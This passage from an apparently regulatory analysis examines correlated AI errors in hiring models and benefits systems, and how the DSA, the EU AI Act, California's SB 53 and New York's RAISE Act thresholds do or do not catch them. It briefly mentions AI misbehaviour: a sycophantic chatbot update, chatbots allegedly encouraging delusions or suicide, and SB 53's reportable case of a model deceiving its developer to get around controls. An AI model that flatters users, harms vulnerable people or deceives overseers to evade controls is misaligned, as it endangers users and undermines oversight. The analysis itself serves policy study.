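| Pymetrics data | 10% | 4% |

Applicants raise the same problem as easy and hard questions. The figures would be the same whether the 15% are people who would do badly in most of these jobs or good candidates whom the games consistently misjudge.

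Bommasani and colleagues say they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't tell whether those who failed everywhere would have done the jobs well. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the paper contains no causal evidence. People who keep failing also have more reason to keep applying, so those who made ten applications may not be typical of other applicants.

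The simulation makes it less likely that many applicants were unsuitable for everything, since each of the 939 people passed at least 52 models. But it doesn't show that the other models' rejections were errors, because a person can be a good candidate for a warehouse job and a poor one for a finance job. I think the study is good evidence that pymetrics applicants had fewer separate chances than the number of their applications suggested, but weak evidence about how often the models shared an error.

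Bana suggests that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first screen to see how they fare, which would help to answer that question. About 3,600 people in the data failed all four of their applications. If employers had interviewed a random 200 of them without knowing about the rejections, and 40% had proved suitable, the margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points. That would be enough to show whether the models were mostly right about this group.

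The 330-day rule makes an easier check possible. Some applicants must have played the games again after their old results expired. If many people who had failed everywhere then did well, a single poor performance had probably caused many of their rejections. Practice could also improve results, so these people would need to be compared with people who had passed the first time.

### What a regulator would have to collect

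Average error rates are almost no guide to whether systems fail the same people. If two systems are each wrong in 30% of cases, the share of cases where both are wrong could be anywhere from zero to 30%. A regulator needs each system's result in each case, and a way to recognise the same person across several employers or agencies. Goel and colleagues want developers to publish models' answers to individual questions for this reason. In the audit that Stanford HAI describes, the researchers also didn't know where companies used the commercial models or whom the models affected.

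Vendors hold most of the records that could fill this gap. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, but the researchers had access only until the end of 2025. Bommasani and colleagues worry that critical findings like theirs will make other vendors less willing to cooperate. They suggest that legislators consider whether to require vendors to give researchers access.

The records also have to be detailed enough to show results for each position. When Bommasani and colleagues combined all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap too small to raise concern under the usual American test for discrimination. When they examined positions separately, 10.6% of positions had a large and statistically significant gap that disadvantaged Black applicants. Averaging could likewise hide a shared error that affects one group in some jobs.

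To count errors, a regulator must know the right answers, and getting them from another AI model would be risky. Goel and colleagues had AI models grade other models' written answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher marks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. An AI judge will tend to miss errors it shares with the model it is grading, so people would have to check at least a sample of cases.

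The comparison should include systems that work differently, and preferably human decisions, so that researchers don't mistake a shared blind spot for hard cases. It also needs harder cases as models improve, because better models make fewer mistakes to compare. Two models that each get 98% of HELM's questions right would make about 280 mistakes each and would share only about six by chance.

A regulator would need error counts over many months to measure correlation within a single system, between its errors about different people. Suppose an office decides 100,000 cases a month and makes 100 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the monthly count should have a standard deviation of about 10. If the observed standard deviation is 33, the variance formula gives a correlation of about 0.0001 between any two people's errors. Case difficulty can distort this estimate too, since a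 month with many complicated claims would raise the count even if the software had no shared fault.

Even an excellent record may not reveal a rare fault. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate in *Modelling software design diversity* that a system must handle about 4,600 cases without failing to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000, and about 46,000 to give the same confidence for once in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to two systems failing together, and it assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently.

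A new payslip format won't appear in last year's records, so a regulator that gives every benefits product the same test cases should include some invented formats. It should also try these formats on people who know how to read payslips. This would show how many towns would make the same mistake if such a change happened, but not how often such changes will happen.

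## Do legal thresholds find the systems that can fail for many people at once?

Giving every benefits product the same test cases would take time, money and access that few regulators have. Lawmakers have mostly chosen figures that are easier to obtain. The EU's Digital Services Act counts a service's users, the systemic-risk tier of the AI Act depends mainly on the computing power used to train a model, and new laws in California and New York count deaths and financial losses. None of these figures measures how often errors occur together. They could still be useful if they mostly pick out systems that can fail for many people at once.

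### Forty-five million users

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on illegal content and other risks from online services. Its strictest tier covers platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. That is about one in ten people in the EU, and the Commission must adjust the figure if the population changes by 5% or more, according to Prighter's copy of the relevant chapter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

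On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot in this tier, based on a count that covers only people who use its search function. OpenAI reported 41.3 million such users for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. In October 2025 it reported 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission designated it ten months later, when the latest figure was 159.1 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

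If the average grew at a steady percentage rate between March and September 2025, it passed 45 million around the middle of April 2025, more than 16 months before the designation. Part of the delay arose because companies only have to publish a six-month average twice a year. Most of it came from a dispute about whether a chatbot could be a search engine at all. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that this was disputed because the Act was written before chatbots became popular. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web.

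OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including illegal content and harm to children, users' mental and physical well-being, elections and fundamental rights. Slaughter and May add that OpenAI must do this every year and before it releases any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Independent auditors will check its work, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. A fine can come long after designation. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*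 (2026).

It isn't clear that these duties would cover a fault like the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. When OpenAI released that update in April 2025, the reported average was still below the threshold of 45 million. The count is now far above it, but flattery is a fault in conversation, not in search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the question open and point out that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which might include the chat function. If Stan is right, OpenAI has to examine how ChatGPT chooses websites but not how it responds to someone in a mental health crisis.

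Which function is counted can therefore matter as much as the threshold. WhatsApp entered the strictest tier in January 2026 because 51.7 million people in the EU used Channels, its feature for broadcasting to followers, although far more use WhatsApp for private messages.

A high user count now also affects who enforces the AI Act. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, only the Commission's AI Office can supervise AI systems that are, or form part of, a designated very large platform or search engine. One reason given in the preamble is the reach of these services. The change makes little difference for ChatGPT, because the regulation gives the AI Office the same power, with some exceptions, over any system whose provider also developed the underlying model. It matters more when a large platform builds a feature on another company's model.

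Such a system's risk class still depends on its intended use, not its user count. But if the system is high-risk, its provider must now report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. An office that receives reports from the whole EU is more likely to notice that several incidents have the same cause.

### Ten trillion trillion calculations

The AI Act's systemic-risk tier is for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to these models' high-impact capabilities. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". That phrase fits a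 shared fault well, since a problem in one model can spread to every product that uses it.

A model can enter the tier without anyone measuring this spread, because Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers). A common rule of thumb estimates the operations as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion pieces of text would be just above the threshold. One with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces would use about a fourteenth of the threshold amount.

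The provider of a model in the tier must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. A provider whose model is above the threshold can still argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks.

Training compute is a reasonable proxy for ability, at least among models that developers trained at about the same time with similar methods. It is useless as a measure of reach, because a model takes the same computing power to train whether ten people use it or a billion. It may be a slightly better guide to correlated errors, since Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, but lawmakers didn't choose the threshold for this reason.

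The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a database copy of the original text, includes the criteria in Annex XIII. Most concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern its use. The Commission must consider how many registered end-users the model has, and must presume that its reach gives it a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The Commission still has to decide whether a model that reaches 10,000 belongs in the tier.

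This presumption can miss a model that many institutions share, depending on which businesses count as its users. Suppose a small general-purpose model supplies 20 makers of hiring software, and each of them sells to 1,000 employers. If only the software makers are registered users of the model, it has 20 business users, far short of the 10,000 required. If the employers count too, it has more than 20,000. An applicant whom the model misjudges faces the same rejections in either case.

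Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires finer distinctions within the tier. For each systemic risk, a developer following the code must define a series of risk tiers based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, the tiers might depend on how much a model could help a novice. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model has reached, so that the developer decides in advance how to respond to a more dangerous model.

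The code requires developers to base these tiers only on capabilities, though they may add other measures, such as the number of users. Every signatory also has to assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and large-scale manipulation. A developer would have to identify correlated hiring errors as a further systemic risk on its own initiative. Because each developer sets its own boundaries between tiers, two developers might put equally dangerous models in different tiers.

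### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute, in a "single incident", to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or something like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

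New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version also required a weapon or criminal conduct by a model, but it didn't contain the words "single incident". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it close to California's law, so the problems with California's wording probably apply in New York too.

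User-count and compute thresholds treat joint and separate failures alike, but California's definition does not. It covers 51 deaths in one explosion but not 51 deaths in 51 separate accidents. This is an extreme form of the view that joint failures deserve extra weight, because it gives separate deaths no weight, however many there are.

The definition groups deaths by event, not by cause. Suppose a faulty chatbot update contributes to the death of one in every 5 million users. If the chatbot has 500 million users, 100 people die, in different homes and over several weeks. This is a joint failure because one decision caused all the deaths, but most people would describe it as 100 incidents. A lawyer could argue that the release of the update was the single incident, and SB 53 doesn't clearly settle which count is right. Stefánsson's example of road deaths that follow from a higher speed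 limit has the same ambiguity.

Several US states have accused OpenAI of causing scattered harms like these. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

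Even if a court accepted every allegation, SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk would fit them poorly. Each harm followed from one person's conversations, so a prosecutor would have to treat ChatGPT's design, or a particular version of it, as the "single incident" the definition requires. Deleting that phrase still wouldn't bring most of the alleged harms within the definition, because they don't involve a weapon, a model that acted alone or one that escaped control. The states could sue without SB 53 because their main allegation concerns how one company described one product to everybody. As in the Robodebt class action, a shared cause lets one court consider many people's losses, but only after the harm has happened.

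The EU's definition of a serious incident avoids the problem because it sets no minimum number of victims. One death is enough if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. Scattered harms can therefore be reported, but someone still has to work out which reports share a cause. The Act's definition of a "widespread infringement" comes closer to counting by cause. It includes breaches of EU law with common features that one operator commits in at least three member states at the same time. An unlawful rule in one company's benefits software could qualify. If the same underlying model led 20 makers of hiring software to break the law, their breaches probably wouldn't qualify together, because the makers are separate operators.

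Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined this gap with ten real cases. They drew up criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, including a rule to group incidents with the same root cause before judging their severity. One case was OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Another was the use of the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at one point about 6,700 an hour.

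SB 53 has no rule for adding up such cases. When the researchers grouped the individual harms, both cases warranted an international response under their criteria. That result must have depended partly on judgement, because neither case reached the required severity in any single category of harm when the researchers scored it against numerical descriptions.

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial firm must already combine related computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues list several of the law's thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients or 10% of users. The percentage is useful for small firms, where a fault could affect every client without reaching 100,000 people. But a firm can combine only the failures it knows about. If one faulty model gave 1,000 small banks wrong results, a supervisor would still have to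 connect their reports.

Computer crashes are also much easier to group by cause than deaths that follow conversations. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 45,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on them. That number would vary by about 200 from year to year through chance alone, so nobody could detect 100 additional deaths from the total. Investigators would have to read the conversations or, if an update was released in stages, compare signs of distress among people who received it early and people who received it later.

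Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm for harms that never stop completely. Banks tolerate a certain level of fraud and investigate when losses rise above it, and a regulator could do the same with signs of crisis among chatbot users. If the share of users showing these signs rose from 0.07% to 0.08%, about 70,000 more people a week would be affected. The method needs agreed definitions and continuous data, but companies have so far published only occasional snapshots. It would also miss a chatbot whose rate was high from the start and stayed there.

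### Four systems, three counts

The differences between these laws are clearest for systems that could each harm a great many people in a different way. The table leaves out the EU's high-risk list.

| System | 45 million users | 10^25 training operations | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot | Covered late, and perhaps only for search | Covered from release if its model is large | Covered for weapons or cyberattacks, but not for scattered harms |
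| Little-known model beneath many hiring tools | Missed | Missed if small, unless the Commission adds it | Missed |
| Benefits formula for a whole country | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Powerful model with few users | Missed | Covered once it is on the EU market | Covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations |

The laws cover the popular chatbot best, partly because more than one applies to it, but this depends on the size of its model. A chatbot running on a model with 8 billion parameters would stay below both compute thresholds no matter how many people used it. If it couldn't search the web, it might not count as a search engine under the Digital Services Act either.

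The model that the hiring tools are built on could misjudge ten million applicants, none of whom would count as its users, because its users are software companies. Hiring software is also neither a platform for public content nor a search engine. If the model's errors cost a million people $2,000 each in wages, the total would be $2 billion, twice California's financial threshold. But that threshold covers damage to property, which probably doesn't include lost wages, and the model would have to be far larger for SB 53 to apply.

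The EU regulates each of the hiring tools as high-risk, which could help a regulator find the model they share. The supplier of a model for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider about the information and technical access the provider needs. A regulator that collected these agreements could see which products use the same model. But the high-risk list doesn't require regulators to collect them, and the duties for hiring tools don't begin until December 2027.

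None of the three laws covers the benefits formula, although it is the system most certain to affect a whole population. Claimants don't use it as they would use a website, and if it is simple arithmetic, nobody trained it. Robodebt raised more than US$1 billion in unlawful debts, but the government collected only part of that, and no frontier model was involved. Robodebt might not even have counted as AI in the EU, because the AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A learned model that decided the same claims would be high-risk under the Act, so two systems that issued identical false debts could face entirely different duties.

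A user count can also miss a powerful model that has few users. For example, a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus could harm many people even if only 200 researchers have access to it. A compute threshold covers such a model as soon as it goes on the EU market. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before that point, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff may not be covered.

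SB 53 is stronger here, because large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its incident-reporting rules are weaker. According to Gomez and colleagues, a developer must report the theft of a model only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, which may happen somewhere the developer can't observe. The only incident that developers must report even if it causes no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

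### What a crude number buys

The best argument for crude thresholds is that thoroughly auditing every AI system would cost too much. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, of which 20 could fail for many people at once, and a thorough audit costs $500,000. Auditing all of them would cost $500 million. If a threshold picks out 50 systems, including 15 of those 20, the audits would cost $25 million. A regulator with a limited budget might reasonably accept missing the other five.

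A fixed number is also predictable, because a developer can estimate its training compute before training starts and plan for the duties that will follow. It couldn't do this with a threshold based on correlation, which depends on what other companies build and on which null model the regulator prefers. Every classification would also invite a dispute between statisticians. A count of users or operations leaves less to argue about, although lawyers can still dispute a system's category, as in the argument over whether ChatGPT was a search engine.

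But the five dangerous systems that the threshold misses are probably not a random selection. A user count will keep missing models that other companies build into their products, and a compute threshold will keep missing simple formulas, however low the regulator sets it. This is much more worrying than missing a few systems of every kind, which a lower threshold or a larger budget could find.

Late classification is a particular problem for joint failures. The reported number of ChatGPT search users rose by 32% during the ten months the Commission was deciding, and a faulty update at any point could have reached all of them. Lawmakers could shorten the wait by making the strictest duties begin automatically some months after a company reports 45 million users. The compute threshold avoids this delay because a developer knows before release whether its model exceeds it, but it may become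 less accurate with age. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take only a quarter of that in 2026. The Commission can adjust the compute threshold.

Companies can also influence the numbers that decide their duties. PPC Land notes that services count their own users and that the Commission publishes the results without endorsing the method. The games platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, reported 46.6 million users, so a method that counted 4% fewer would have put it below the threshold. There is no sign that Roblox or OpenAI manipulated its figures, and both reported numbers that brought them stricter duties. Model developers can also add ability with much less training compute by training a small model on a large one's answers or letting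 a model reason for longer before it answers.

None of the three thresholds could distinguish the benefits office with independent errors from the one with a shared fault before that fault occurred. California's count might do so afterward, but by then the office would have wrongly denied benefits to a million people. The thresholds would also miss the 1,000 towns whose benefits products share a model.

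A regulator could measure the problem more directly, with little extra work, by counting how many high-risk products depend on each model. The written agreements between suppliers and providers should already contain most of this information. If the regulator then tested only products built on models that support, say, 20 or more high-risk products, it would find the hiring model without testing the whole market. It would still miss a formula that a government writes and runs itself. For public benefits, it could use a simpler figure that every government already has, the number of people whose payments the formula decides.
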